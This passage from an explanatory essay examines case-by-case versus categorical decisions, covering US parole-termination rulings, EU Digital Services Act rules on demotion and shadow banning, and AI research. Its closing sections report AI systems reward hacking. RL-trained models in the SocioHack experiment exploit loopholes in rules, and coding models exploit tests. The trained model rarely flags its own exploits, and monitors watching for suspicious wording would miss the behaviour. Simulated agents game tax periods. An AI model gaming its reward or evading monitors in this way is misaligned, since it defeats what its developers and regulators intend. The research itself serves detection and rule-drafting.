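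The Trump administration's strongest practical argument is that policies of this kind become much easier to adopt than to undo if one administration can admit people by category and the next has to consider each of them before reversing the decision. Sauer called this a "one-way ratchet" and described reviewing 532,000 people as "a colossal undertaking". At half an hour each, the reviews would take 266,000 hours, or about 150 officers working for a year. That is a lot of work, but the government had already considered each of these people at least once. The argument also assumes that the government made the original grants by category, which the two sides dispute.

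Sauer also noted that immigration policy had featured heavily in the 2024 election. This is close to Holmes's reasoning in *Bi-Metallic*, since voters had chosen the officials who made the new policy. The parolees could not vote, but the Biden administration had warned in its notices that DHS could end parole at any time. In October 2024 it also announced that it would not extend grants under these programmes beyond two years.

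Ending parole by category made the government easier to sue. Judge Talwani let the plaintiffs represent several hundred thousand people because the notice had ended everyone's parole on the same terms. The government appealed her rulings on this, but it did not argue the point in its first appeal and in November 2025 agreed to drop the second (Talwani, 2026, *Memorandum*).

### Rulings on other parolees in 2026

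In December 2025 DHS announced that it would end parole for another group, who had come from seven Latin American and Caribbean countries to join relatives who were American citizens or permanent residents. The government had invited these relatives to apply, and many families had waited years for the invitation. The parolees expected to stay until permanent visas became available, and some had sold their homes.

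In January 2026 the district court suspended those endings too, on grounds that didn't depend on the words "case-by-case". Talwani (2026), in *Memorandum & Order*, found that DHS had ignored what people gave up to move and had relied on fears of fraud without evidence that any of these parolees had committed it. DHS cited an internal audit that found more than 700 supporter applications filed in the names of dead people. But it didn't give the court the audit, and nothing connected the applications to anyone who had received parole.

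DHS's regulations also required it to give each person written notice. DHS argued that publishing the decision in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, was enough. Talwani disagreed, and thought the Constitution probably required individual notice as well. A general decision may remove the right to a hearing, but the people affected still had a right to know about it. DHS had sent electronic notices to fewer than half of them, nine days before their parole was due to end, and fewer than a quarter had opened one.

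Federal agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before adopting it. This is the main safeguard for category-level decisions, and the plaintiffs argued that DHS had skipped it. Talwani held that the requirement probably didn't apply because the Secretary had kept the power to make case-by-case exceptions, which made the announcement a policy statement rather than a binding rule.

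The announcement was thus general enough for DHS to avoid individual review, but because it allowed exceptions, DHS could also avoid public comment. Talwani accepted DHS's word that the exceptions were real, but observed that the notices sent to parolees didn't mention them. She wrote that the plaintiffs could raise the argument again if DHS kept sending notices like that.

A much larger case concerned people who had booked appointments at the Mexican border through a government app, CBP One. More than 900,000 entered this way, according to Bloomberg Government's *DHS Termination of App-Linked Parole Reversed By Judge* (2026). In April 2025, DHS emailed many of them that it was ending their parole and that it was "time for you to leave the United States", The Jerusalem Post reported.

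On 31 March 2026 Judge Allison Burroughs, of the same district court, cancelled those terminations for people who had received the email and were still in the country. The statute requires an official to decide that the purposes of their parole have been served, and DHS had no record of that decision. But she dismissed the claim that DHS couldn't end parole by category, because another statute bars courts from reviewing decisions that Congress left to the Secretary's discretion. Burroughs concluded that she could review whether DHS had followed the required procedure but not whether it could act on the whole group, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Doe v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*.

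DHS supplied the missing step three weeks later, on 21 April, when the head of the border agency, Rodney Scott, signed a memo finding that the purposes of these paroles had been served. DHS prepared to send each person a new notice and called the notices individualised, but they all relied on Scott's one finding about the group. This looks like batching, because each person would get a separate notice but there is no sign that anyone had examined their case.

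Burroughs refused to block the new notices, saying that her order had not given anyone "a substantive entitlement to parole". On 15 July she confirmed that DHS could end parole again, but penalised the department for doing so before repairing the damage from its first attempt. DHS had to identify people whose asylum or other immigration cases had suffered and document its efforts to undo the harm, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported DHS sends parole termination and self deportation notices to people paroled*. The court's docket listed no appeal when the Clearinghouse last updated it in June.

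The procedural ruling was of some help to people with pending asylum cases, and it required a senior official to put a finding in writing, but it didn't require anyone to read a parolee's file.

### Writing a rule that covers reversal

Whoever writes a per-case rule should list the acts it covers, such as granting, refusing, renewing, shortening and ending. The parole statute attaches "case-by-case" only to granting. California's rule for insurers covers denials and changes but not approvals, which fits its purpose of protecting patients from wrongful denials. In 1996 Congress may have wanted the opposite, to limit grants but not endings, because its main concern was that officials were letting in too many people. To protect people already in the country as well, it could have written that the Secretary may "grant, shorten or end parole only on a case-by-case basis". It could also have expressly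 allowed endings by category. Either wording would have avoided a year of argument in the courts about the statute's singular nouns.

Requiring individual review of every reversal would sometimes be a mistake. If a bank learns that thieves have copied 10,000 of its cards, it should cancel them all immediately, without considering each customer. It would also be unfair to let one official approve cases in bulk and make the next undo them one by one. A rule could avoid this by requiring as much individual attention to end a permission as the first official gave when granting it.

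Alternatively, the agency could make a general finding, then give everyone written notice and time to explain why their case is different. Officials would review only the cases of people who replied. If a tenth of the 532,000 parolees had replied, spending half an hour on each case would have occupied about 15 officers for a year. This would miss people who didn't understand the notice or were afraid to answer it, so the agency should also check a random sample of those who didn't reply.

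The rule should also specify which facts an official must consider about each person and which questions a general policy can settle. Otherwise an agency can call almost any process "case by case" if each file contains a separate form. Finally, the rule should specify who can enforce it. In the CBP One case, the court did not decide whether DHS could act by category, because it had no power to consider the question.

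## Social media posts removed one by one or ranked lower as a class

A social media company can limit what people see by deleting individual posts or by changing the formula that ranks posts in everyone's feed. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) gives the author of a deleted post the right to be told why and to appeal. An author whose posts reach fewer people because of a new formula often has neither right.

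### Duties for each post and duties for the system

Under Article 17, a platform that restricts a post because it is illegal or breaks the platform's terms must send the author a *statement of reasons*. The statement must explain what the platform did, which facts and law or term it relied on, whether it used software, and how the author can challenge the decision. The duty covers removing a post, making it less visible, stopping payments and suspending accounts. The main exception is for deceptive commercial content posted in high volume, which roughly means advertising spam.

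Article 20 gives the author at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform can't leave the decision entirely to software. Under Article 21, the author can also take the dispute to a certified independent body, though its decision isn't binding. The author can go to court at any point. These rules provide for review case by case, usually of a single post or account.

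Other articles apply to the system as a whole. Article 27 requires platforms to describe the main parameters of their *recommender systems*, the software that chooses and orders what each user sees, and to explain why some parameters matter more than others. Under Article 34, only services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess, at least once a year, whether their design or use creates *systemic risks*, for example to elections, freedom of expression or children. They must also do this before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must take reasonable measures against the risks they find and pay for a yearly independent audit.

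The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking these rules. But a platform can comply with Articles 27 and 34 without telling any particular author that their posts now reach fewer people.

### Ten million views lost in two ways

If a platform removes 10,000 posts that would each have received 1,000 views, their authors lose 10 million views in total, and the platform has to send 10,000 statements of reasons.

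Now suppose the platform adjusts its ranking formula instead, and a million posts each get 990 views rather than 1,000. They again lose 10 million views in total, but the platform may not have to send any statements.

An author whose post is removed reaches nobody, while one who loses ten viewers out of a thousand has little to complain about, which is a good reason to protect people against removal first. The 1% cut could still matter if most of the million posts supported the same party in a close election. The authors would be unlikely to notice it, because an ordinary post's views can easily vary by more than 1% for other reasons.

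A platform could also repeat the change. Ten successive cuts of 1% would leave each post with 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%, of its original views. The million posts would then have lost about 96 million views, even though each cut looked trivial.

### When a lower ranking counts as a demotion

The platform in the example might have to issue a million statements or none, depending on what counts as a restriction of visibility. Recital 55, an explanatory passage in the DSA, includes "demotion in ranking or in recommender systems". But demotion is hard to define because every ranking puts some posts below others. Unlike a removed post, which would otherwise have stayed up, a post in twentieth place has no obvious position it would otherwise have held.

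Leerssen (2023), in *An end to shadow banning?*, proposes a way to distinguish demotion from ordinary ranking, using Facebook's description of its own feed. Facebook first selects several hundred posts that a user might want to see. It then gives each one a relevance score, based mainly on how likely the user is to react to it. Separate programs then look for problems such as spam or borderline content, and lower the scores of posts they flag. Leerssen defines *demotion* as this later reduction of an engagement-based score. A platform can tell whether it has demoted a post, even if nobody can work out how many views the post would have had otherwise.

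Suppose a platform awards one point for each like it expects a post to receive and four for each comment. A post about pension reform with 20 expected likes and 20 expected comments scores 100. If a program flags the post as borderline and cuts its score by 40%, to 60, that cut is a demotion under Leerssen's definition, and the author should receive a statement.

If the platform instead counts each comment as only two points, the pension post also scores 60. A cake recipe with 80 expected likes and five expected comments falls only from 100 to 90. The pension post is now well below the recipe, as it would have been after a demotion, but the platform has changed how it measures relevance for everyone and made no decision about that post.

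Facebook introduced an "Angry" reaction in 2016 and at first gave it more weight than a like when ranking posts. The company cut that weight to zero after finding that posts with many angry reactions were often low in quality or contained disinformation. Leerssen uses this example to show that a duty to report demotions will miss important uses of a platform's power over ranking.

Leerssen still thinks demotions deserve their own safeguards, because a later reduction in rank lets a platform single out a particular person or opinion, whereas changing the value of comments or reactions affects posts only indirectly. This distinction is reasonable, but weaker if the platform first tests a new formula on some users and knows which kinds of post will rank lower. He also warns that Article 17 might encourage companies to move their most controversial measures into parts of the ranking process that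 the law doesn't recognise as moderation.

Exempting very small demotions, such as those of 1%, could limit the number of statements. Leerssen advises against a numerical threshold because the effect of a demotion is hard to calculate. A platform could also get around a threshold by splitting one demotion into several that each fell below it.

### An account that X hid from search

The first known court ruling on Article 17 concerned Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal academic and privacy activist with more than 20,000 followers on X. In October 2023 he posted about criticism of an EU proposal to scan private messages for child sexual abuse material. X's software wrongly flagged the post as possible abuse material and restricted his whole account. His posts no longer appeared in search results or in the feeds of people who didn't follow him.

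X didn't tell Mekić about the restriction, and he found out from other users. Restricting someone without telling them is often called *shadow banning*. Mekić emailed X and received an automatic reply, then sued. In January 2024, X's lawyers confirmed that the post had triggered a temporary restriction, which X had lifted after finding that the post broke no rules.

The Court of Amsterdam (2024) ruled on 5 July that X had breached Article 17 of the DSA. X argued that the article covers restrictions on specific posts, whereas it had restricted an entire account. The judge replied that the larger restriction included the smaller one. X also pointed to the huge number of posts on its platform, but the judge held that a company's size doesn't excuse it from the DSA, which places more obligations on large platforms.

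The judge refused to make a formal declaration about Article 17, because by then Mekić knew why X had restricted him and hadn't claimed any harm from the breach. Mekić received $1.87, the part of his subscription fee that covered the days he was restricted. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, calls this the first award of damages under the DSA, but the judge based the award on X's breach of its contract with a paying customer. X also had to give Mekić a proper point of contact or pay €100 for each day of delay, up to €100,000.

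Mekić had used a European procedure for small claims. X objected, partly on the grounds that the procedure allowed no appeal. X did appeal in a parallel case about Mekić's right under the GDPR to see the data it held about him. According to *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA* (Golunova, 2024), the lower court had backed its order in that case with a penalty of €4,000 a day.

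ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) reports that on 14 April 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected most of X's argument that its internal notes on Mekić's account were trade secrets. After reading the uncensored notes, the judges let X withhold its employees' names and the exact times of automated actions, which might help people running bots, but not the labels it had attached to the account. The Dutch state secretary for justice, van Bruggen (2026), told parliament in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak* that the ruling took effect immediately.

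These cases would have been harder to bring if the restrictions had been less visible. Anyone could search for Mekić's account and see that it was missing. Leerssen points out that users will find it much harder to prove that a platform has ranked their posts lower in other people's feeds, and may need help from regulators, auditors or researchers.

The judge's reasoning about larger and smaller restrictions could also extend beyond accounts. If hiding an account restricts every post on it, then reducing the visibility of a topic might restrict every post about it. The judge didn't have to consider this question. Taken far enough, the reasoning would make each adjustment to a ranking formula count as millions of restrictions, and the people who wrote the posts would receive so many statements that they would probably stop reading them.

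### Meta's reduction of political content

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, adopted a policy of this kind in 2021. It began by showing less political content to a small share of Facebook users in Canada, Brazil, Indonesia and the United States, because people had said they wanted less politics in their feeds. Political posts made up about 6% of what Americans saw on Facebook at the time. Later that year Meta said it would give less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share a political post, and in 2022 it applied the approach worldwide. In February 2024 it announced that Instagram and Threads would stop recommending political posts from accounts users didn't follow, unless users opted in.

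This decision applied to political posts as a class. Software had to classify individual posts as political, but a councillor's accurate post about a bus route could lose readers for the same reason as a rant about a stolen election. There were respectable reasons for the policy, since users had asked for it and it didn't openly favour any party. But it probably favoured politicians who already had many followers over newcomers who needed recommendations to find an audience.

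It is unclear whether Meta owed the authors statements of reasons. Article 17 covers restrictions on posts that are illegal or incompatible with a platform's terms, and political posts were neither. Meta could also argue that giving less weight to comments was part of calculating relevance, which would put it outside Leerssen's definition. But Meta did this only for political posts, which makes the change more targeted than the one to the "Angry" reaction. Instagram's refusal to recommend political posts to people who didn't follow the author looks more like what X did to Mekić.

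The European Commission opened an investigation in April 2024 that covered whether Meta had met its duties to give reasons and allow appeals when it demoted political content, and its duty to assess risks to public debate and elections. Meta called the policy "pretty blunt" and began to reverse it in January 2025, before the Commission had reached a decision. By then the policy had been in place for almost four years, including during a European Parliament election.

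Instagram did show that some individual notice is possible under a general policy. People with professional accounts could check whether their political posts had made them ineligible for recommendation, and could request a review. This would help a baker whose post about sourdough starters had been classified as political, but not the councillor, whose post really was political and who objected to the policy.

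### What 439 million statements show

Platforms must send a copy of each statement of reasons, without personal data, to a public database run by the Commission. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, analysed 439 million statements that eight large platforms submitted between 25 September 2023 and 25 January 2024. For each one, they looked at how the platform found the content and made its decision, how long this took, and which countries the restriction applied in. They also compared countries by the number of statements per 1,000 monthly users.

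Platforms applied 99.13% of the decisions throughout the EU or the slightly larger European Economic Area. Most decisions were automated, but TikTok supplied 235 million of the statements, so the overall figures largely describe TikTok. Automated decisions were faster. When TikTok restricted content only in France, it relied more on people to find the content, and the median delay was over 30 days. This doesn't prove that people take longer over the same post, because platforms may send them the difficult cases.

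X reported no automation and said that it had acted on all the content on the day it found it, but its transparency report, which the DSA also requires, described automated moderation. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, found the same contradiction in a study of the database's first 100 days. X had also labelled 99.8% of the content it restricted as synthetic media, such as images made by AI, although most posts on X are ordinary text.

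The database doesn't link to the posts, so nobody can use it to check whether a particular decision was right. None of the eight platforms reported the language of the posts, so researchers can't tell whether software makes more mistakes in Latvian than in German. The statements also show little about how many people read each post, so the number of statements is a poor guide to how much speech a platform has suppressed.

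Even the number of statements is unreliable. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares 630 million statements from the second half of 2025 with the platforms' own reports for the same months. The table shows how many times platforms said they had acted on their own initiative against content that broke their terms.

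| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

The two columns should roughly match. A regulator who relied on the database alone would have missed almost all of these actions. The gaps don't prove that YouTube failed to notify nearly 30 million people, since it could have notified them without sending copies to the Commission, or counted differently in its report.

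The database is even less useful for finding a change in how platforms treat a whole subject. In *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database*, Shahi, Tessa and colleagues (2025) examined 1.58 billion statements from March to October 2024, before and after the European Parliament election in June. They found no clear change in the number of restrictions around the election, but couldn't tell whether platforms had carried on as usual or vague entries had hidden the changes. For example, YouTube reported a sudden rise in restrictions on advertisements for "other restricted businesses", which may or may not have been related to politics.

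Meta was reducing political content throughout those months. If it did so by adjusting relevance scores and sent no statements, the policy would not appear in any of the 1.58 billion records.

### What risk assessments and audits have shown

The effects of such a policy would most naturally appear in a risk assessment under Article 34. The largest platforms published their first assessments and audits in late November 2024. These documents list many dangers and countermeasures, but outsiders can rarely judge from them how well the measures work. In 2025, a group of civil society organisations complained that the assessments focused on harmful user posts and included too little about the platforms' own design and few useful figures.

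The audits helped outsiders see more clearly whether companies complied with particular articles, and auditors found breaches at several companies. However, an auditor who confirms that a company has a procedure for assessing its ranking system has not necessarily measured what the system does. The companies also choose and pay their auditors, which gives the auditors some reason to be lenient.

More figures won't help much unless platforms explain them. In the reports that Trujillo and colleagues studied in 2026, YouTube said its moderation software was 98.9% accurate on users' content but had a recall of 0.15%, which normally means that it caught about one in 670 of the posts it should have caught. Both figures can be correct if few posts break the rules. If 100 posts in 10,000 do, software that never flags anything is 99% accurate. Readers of the report also can't rule out that YouTube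 calculated recall in some unusual way.

The most useful figure for a ranking change would be the number of views each category of post gained or lost. A platform can estimate this by trying a new formula on a small group of users and comparing their feeds with everyone else's. In the earlier example, it would see that a million posts were about to lose 10 million views, and could check whether those posts came mostly from one party, language or region. Leerssen suggests that platforms keep a public log of important ranking changes under Article 27. If the log included these estimates, authors could at least find out that their kind of post had lost readers, without receiving a separate letter about each post.

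Courts can enforce some duties at the level of the ranking system. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram kept returning users to the algorithmic feed after they had chosen a chronological one. In October 2025, the Amsterdam court ordered Meta to preserve that choice for Dutch users (Golunova, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*, 2025). Meta appealed, but made the required changes in January 2026 (DSA Observatory, *Ineffective by design*, 2026). Bits of Freedom didn't have to show that any particular post had lost views. The remedy protects readers more than authors, though, because most people will probably keep the default feed.

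### Whether to oversee posts or systems

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek argued for more oversight of this kind in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022). She argues that platforms decide far too many cases for anyone to review them carefully, and that the most important choices come earlier, such as how many mistakes to tolerate, which languages to hire moderators for and how confident software must be before it removes something. She therefore considers it misleading to picture moderation, as lawyers often do, as a series of small trials in which a platform applies its rules to one post after another and an appeal corrects its mistakes.

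Suppose a platform's software removes posts that it rates at least 90% likely to break the rules, and the company lowers the threshold to 80%. The software will then remove more harmful posts, but also more harmless ones. People whose posts are wrongly removed can appeal, but they can't use an appeal to argue that 80% is too low. Douek would rather have regulators examine how companies make such choices. Her proposals include separating the staff who enforce the rules from those responsible for growth or government relations, and requiring companies to keep records and publish plans that outsiders can check.

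Kate Klonick, another legal scholar, replied in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023) that Douek had exaggerated the contrast with earlier work. Researchers had been studying moderation as a system for years. In 2018, Klonick had described how Facebook passed cases between tiers of moderators according to their seriousness. Her complaint about Douek's treatment of other scholars is fair, but it doesn't weaken the case for examining systems. It suggests, though, that the choice between systems and individual cases is partly false.

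Mekić's case shows what an individual dispute can add. An audit might have reported the percentage of accounts that X's software for detecting child abuse material got wrong, but it might not have revealed that the software could hide a critic of a law on such material. That mistake is much more worrying than its frequency suggests. Mekić noticed it because it happened to him, and he had the legal knowledge to pursue it.

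A successful appeal also restores the user's post or account, which matters to that person whatever the overall error rate. But appeals depend on people knowing that the platform has acted and being able to explain why it was wrong. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram didn't let users give explanations or evidence when they appealed. People also don't appeal when a platform leaves their own harmful posts up, so appeals can make it look too strict even when it misses most of what it should remove.

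A platform could learn more from the appeals it does receive by looking for similar cases each time it admits a mistake. When X found that Mekić's post was harmless, it could have searched for other accounts that its software had restricted for discussing the same proposal, and lifted those restrictions too. The DSA gives Mekić a right to have his own complaint considered, but it doesn't clearly require X to look for similar cases.

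## An experiment with AI models trained to profit under written rules

The people who planned Project Soy knew which tax they were avoiding. An AI model could produce a similar plan without being asked, if its training rewards results under rules that have gaps. Researchers at King's College London, Fudan University and the Alan Turing Institute tested this in 2026 in the SocioHack experiment. Their model's plans matched 61% of the fixes that had closed loopholes in real rules, although its training data probably already described many of those loopholes.

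### Reinforcement learning and reward hacking

In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The score is usually an imperfect measure of what the developers want. *Reward hacking* is getting a high score in a way they didn't intend. The researcher Nan Jiang gave *Science* the example of chatbots that put "beautifully formatted bullet points" ahead of the content of an answer, as quoted by the blog Simanaitis Says (2026).

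Coding offers clearer cases, because a model can pass a test by exploiting the test instead of writing a program that works. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such failures, cites a comparison of two related DeepSeek models. The first exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases, and a version trained with reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%. The survey presents this result as suggestive because the comparison covers only one family of models.

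A per-case rule, like a score, is weak because it specifies something measurable, such as 10 trees or $10,000, and leaves most of its purpose unstated. This similarity led Wei Liu, a doctoral student at King's College London, to ask what would stop a model that games its training from gaming real laws too.

### What the model had to do

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 460*, describes SocioHack's 72 simulated settings. Thirty-two historical settings reproduce real rules whose loopholes were found and later closed, such as the American rules on share trading by company insiders. The researchers removed the fixes and kept them as an answer key. Another 20 settings have invented rules with a planted weakness. For the last 20, a language model moved those invented rules into fantasy worlds, so that a hospital became a "restoration sanctum" with the same incentives.

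The researchers generated the invented settings from a sample about schools rewarded for their graduation rate. If 80 of 100 students graduate, the rate is 80%. If ten of the weakest students leave before the end, 80 of 90 graduate and the rate rises to 89%, even though no student has learned more.

Each round of the experiment had four steps:

1. The main model, Qwen3-30B, read the rules and the scoring and wrote six plans for getting a high score.
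2. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, worked out which actions each plan involved, predicted the consequences and added up the points.
3. Training made plans like the high-scoring ones more likely.
4. When a plan had exploited a loophole, Gemini wrote a repair, and the next round's rules included it.

The reward was a plan's total points, which rose with good outcomes and fell with bad ones. In a social media setting, a plan earned one point per 1,000 views, but lost 10 each time the platform removed content and 100 if it suspended the account. A plan that led to 200,000 views and two removals would earn 180 points from those outcomes. The instructions didn't mention loopholes, and the model couldn't see the answer key or the formulas behind the predictions.

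### How much the training added

After ten rounds, the researchers compared the resulting 60 plans with the answer key. The trained model had used weaknesses that 61.25% of the historical repairs were meant to close. Its *precision*, the share of its strategies that matched a real repair, was 90.85%.

The researchers also tried methods that left the model unchanged. In repeated sampling, the model wrote many plans, and in evolutionary search, it combined and altered the most successful ones.

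| Method | Historical repairs matched | Invented rules | Fantasy versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

On the historical rules, training beat repeated sampling by 7.5 percentage points. One of these settings, about airline tickets, had ten repairs in its answer key. If the others did too, which fits the published percentages, the total was 196 repairs out of 320 with training and 172 with repeated sampling, a difference of less than one repair per setting.

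Most of the ability therefore existed before the training. That is worrying because far more people can ask a model for 60 plans than can train one. Clark called the high scores "totally unsurprising" because the tasks mostly test what a model can do.

The gap also doesn't show whether the model discovered the loopholes or remembered them. Lawyers, journalists and legislators had written about these loopholes, often while describing how they were closed, and those accounts may have been in the model's training data. Training to profit under the rules could have improved the model's recall of those accounts, its reasoning about rules, or both.

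The fantasy settings partly test whether the model relies on recognising particular laws, because invented institutions such as the restoration sanctum have no news coverage. Repeated sampling matched 60.60% of the repairs there, so the model didn't need that recognition. But training gave worse results than sampling in those settings. The researchers explain this by saying that each setting has a single concentrated weakness, which leaves little to learn once a plan exploits it.

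A different result is better evidence that training taught something general. A model trained only on the historical rules beat models trained directly on the invented and fantasy rules by more than 15 points. That figure is inflated because it comes from the best of several saved versions, but remembering real loopholes would be of limited help under a fantasy guild's rules.

The researchers also cite a setting about drug patents, where the first repairs followed the order of real reforms in 2003 and 2013, and later ones resembled proposals that Congress had not passed as of 2026. The later repairs are weak evidence of originality, because those proposals were public too.

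### How far to trust the scores

Gemini predicted the consequences of each plan, wrote the repairs and judged which plans matched the answer key, so anything it tends to miss could affect all three tasks. The researchers had people check two parts of its work.

To check the matching, two people examined 100 pairs of plans and repairs, half of which Gemini had called matches. They disagreed on 17 pairs, which suggests that whether two loopholes are "the same" is partly a matter of opinion. A third person settled those 17. Gemini agreed with the final answer on 93 of the 100 pairs. Guessing would get about 50 right, so agreement beyond chance is (0.93 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.86, which is high.

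In three of its seven errors, Gemini counted following a rule as exploiting a loophole. For example, it matched a plan to remove pre-ticked consent boxes with a repair that banned them. In the other four, it missed a real match, so the errors don't clearly favour the model.

The 61% also overstates the number of separate discoveries, because a single broad plan can match many repairs. In the airline setting, one plan matched nine of the ten. That plan mixed ordinary advice, such as booking early, with ways of escaping the airline's notice, which are closer to concealment than to following the letter of a rule.

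In the other check, two people reviewed Gemini's reading of each of 64 plans, and 115 of the 128 verdicts (89.8%) accepted its list of the actions involved. Both reviewers accepted the reading for all 18 plans that involved no listed action, but for only 34 of the other 46. They didn't assess whether the consequences Gemini predicted were realistic, although the points depended on those predictions.

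The researchers tested whether the model had merely learned Gemini's scoring preferences. They showed it 441 pairs of plans, and it picked the one Gemini had scored higher 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance. This is weak evidence against that explanation, because training can adapt a model to its scorer without enabling it to explain or predict the scores.

No regulator or opposing lawyer examined the plans, and there was no judge to disregard literal compliance, as the Tenth Circuit did with Project Soy. The researchers treat the results as evidence of a mechanism rather than a measure of economic damage. They repeated the training on four other openly available models, which matched 46% to 52% of the historical repairs, but didn't test the leading companies' closed models.

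### What happened as repairs accumulated

In five historical settings, the researchers ran 100 rounds instead of ten, and loopholes kept appearing. The airline setting produced 65 loopholes and 54 repairs, and the drug patent setting produced 64 loopholes and 58 repairs.

Many of the repairs were poor. Gemini often wrote repairs that blocked the visible way of earning points but left the underlying weakness in place, and later plans used the same weakness with wording that complied with the repair. The town council would be making this kind of repair if it lowered its felling limit from 10 trees to 9.

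Even so, the repairs seem to have made the loopholes less profitable. Scores peaked early and then declined in four of the five settings. In the last round, 17% of the airline plans passed the experiment's checks, and no plans passed in the other four settings. One very profitable loophole may matter more to a regulator than a hundred that earn almost nothing, so the number still being found is a poor measure of failure.

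Multiplying the point deductions by 20 delayed the first successful loophole, but the model still found most of the historical ones. A deduction for a suspended account, for example, has no effect on a plan that never gets the account suspended.

The models' own safeguards were weak too. They often refused blunt requests to hack a system, but almost never refused to pursue a high score, even when the resulting plans exploited loopholes. When the researchers asked the trained model to review the loopholes it had found, it flagged only 37% as exploitative. A monitor that checks requests for suspicious wording would miss most of this behavior. The researchers recommend checking outcomes, especially for deployed agents, whose individually permissible actions may be harmful only in combination.

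### Splitting and timing

The appendix does not count the strategies that rely on splitting, timing or batching. Its ten types of loophole describe how the researchers built the invented settings, not what the models found, and it sorts the historical settings only by field of regulation.

Several of the ten types resemble splitting. One covers dividing a case into several to raise an agency's count, another covers using several accounts to multiply an allowance meant for one person, and a third covers behaviour that clusters just below a threshold. The timing type covers taking gains now and leaving the costs for later, not spreading an activity across time windows. None of the ten matches batching, perhaps because the models played people subject to rules more often than officials applying them.

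An older simulation gives a clear example of timing. *The AI Economist* (2020) used reinforcement learning to train four simulated workers, who gathered wood and stone, traded, and built houses for coins. It also trained a planner to set their taxes, aiming to balance equality against total income. Each run had ten tax periods, and the workers paid tax on what they earned in each.

The workers learned to reduce their tax by alternating between high and low incomes from one period to the next. The paper illustrates this with the most skilled worker in a single run. This example shows that the behaviour can arise, but not how common it was.

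Suppose the tax is 50% on a worker's first 100 coins in a period and 20% on anything above that. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two periods pays 50 + 50 = 100 coins in tax. A worker who earns 200 in the first period and nothing in the second pays 50 + 20 = 70. If the two rates were reversed, the worker with steady earnings would pay less, because all of those earnings would be taxed at 20%. The planner's tax rates rose with income in some ranges and fell in others, so workers could reduce their total tax by alternating between high and low earnings in some cases.

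In this example, the window is the tax period. An inspector who looked at only one period would see a correct payment on a real income. Taxing the workers on their average income across both periods would remove the advantage.

### Searching draft rules for gaps

The SocioHack paper suggests that regulators run this kind of search before a rule takes effect. A town council could give a model its draft felling rule, award a point for each tree felled and deduct a little for each permit. The model would presumably propose ten permits for ten trees each. The council could then change the draft to count each owner's felling together, and run the search again.

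This would suit the European Court of Justice's approach to Ireland's planting thresholds, which it judged by what they allowed, without requiring proof of abuse. The council would learn of the gap without losing a wood. It would have to choose carefully what earns points, though, because a search that rewards only felling won't reveal that the rule also lets someone drain a pond.

A draft rule may still have loopholes even if a search finds none, since SocioHack's best method missed 39% of the known historical repairs. Experts would also have to check anything the search did find, because the researchers describe the output as hypotheses rather than legal advice, and a new rule has no known repairs to compare it with.

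People should usually be able to understand the loopholes these models find. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes an earlier forecast that an AI told to maximise profit legally would find some tricks "beyond human comprehension". SocioHack's plans, however, were short texts in ordinary language. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, improved a model's scores by rewriting its instructions instead of retraining it. The new instructions described the reward hacks explicitly, and the researchers could delete those passages while keeping the legitimate improvements. Regulators who want to understand a loophole, not just learn that one exists, may find this approach more useful than reinforcement learning.

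Other researchers have built tools for tax law. Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, combined a language model with planning software to expose avoidance schemes in a case study. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) uses a language model to help translate provisions into formal logic, so that a conventional program can look for contradictions. It proposes doing this while a law is being drafted. Such a check would help with conflicting provisions but not with the 10-tree rule, which is consistent and still allows splitting.

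German researchers have since used language models to look for gaps in current law, which partly answers the objection about memory. *AIs Hacking the Law* (Schneier, 2026) quotes them as saying they found a substantial number and that, to their knowledge, none had been recorded before. They published only those they thought wouldn't cause serious harm. They also note that courts neutralize most exploits through interpretation, so a gap that looks usable on paper may fail before a judge.

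Officials could rank the gaps a search finds by urgency, using criteria similar to those in *Legal Zero-Days as a Novel Security Risk for AI Agents* (Diakopoulos, 2026). The paper describes work by Sadler and Sherburn on the most dangerous gaps, which are new, take effect before any court can act, could cause significant harm to society and take a long time to fix. A gap that an agency can close by changing its own rules can wait longer than one that needs an act of parliament.

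It is unclear whether these searches will help regulators more than the people they regulate. The essay *can we rely on law*, a response to SocioHack, points out that governments can prepare a rule in private with the best models available. But once the rule is published, companies can search it for loopholes with newer models, and companies act faster than legislatures. The essay describes a hypothetical bill, drafted with a leading model in 2027, that turns out to be full of loopholes when it takes effect three months later.

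The essay's remedies include quicker redrafting and broader standards that judges can apply to plans nobody foresaw. It acknowledges that if thousands of companies each arrive with a different plausible workaround, courts applying those standards must consider each one individually, and the companies can carry on in the meantime. It would be better for a regulator to repeat the search for loopholes whenever much stronger models appear, and for an agency to have the power to close them without waiting for a new law.

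## AI agents whose actions are approved one at a time

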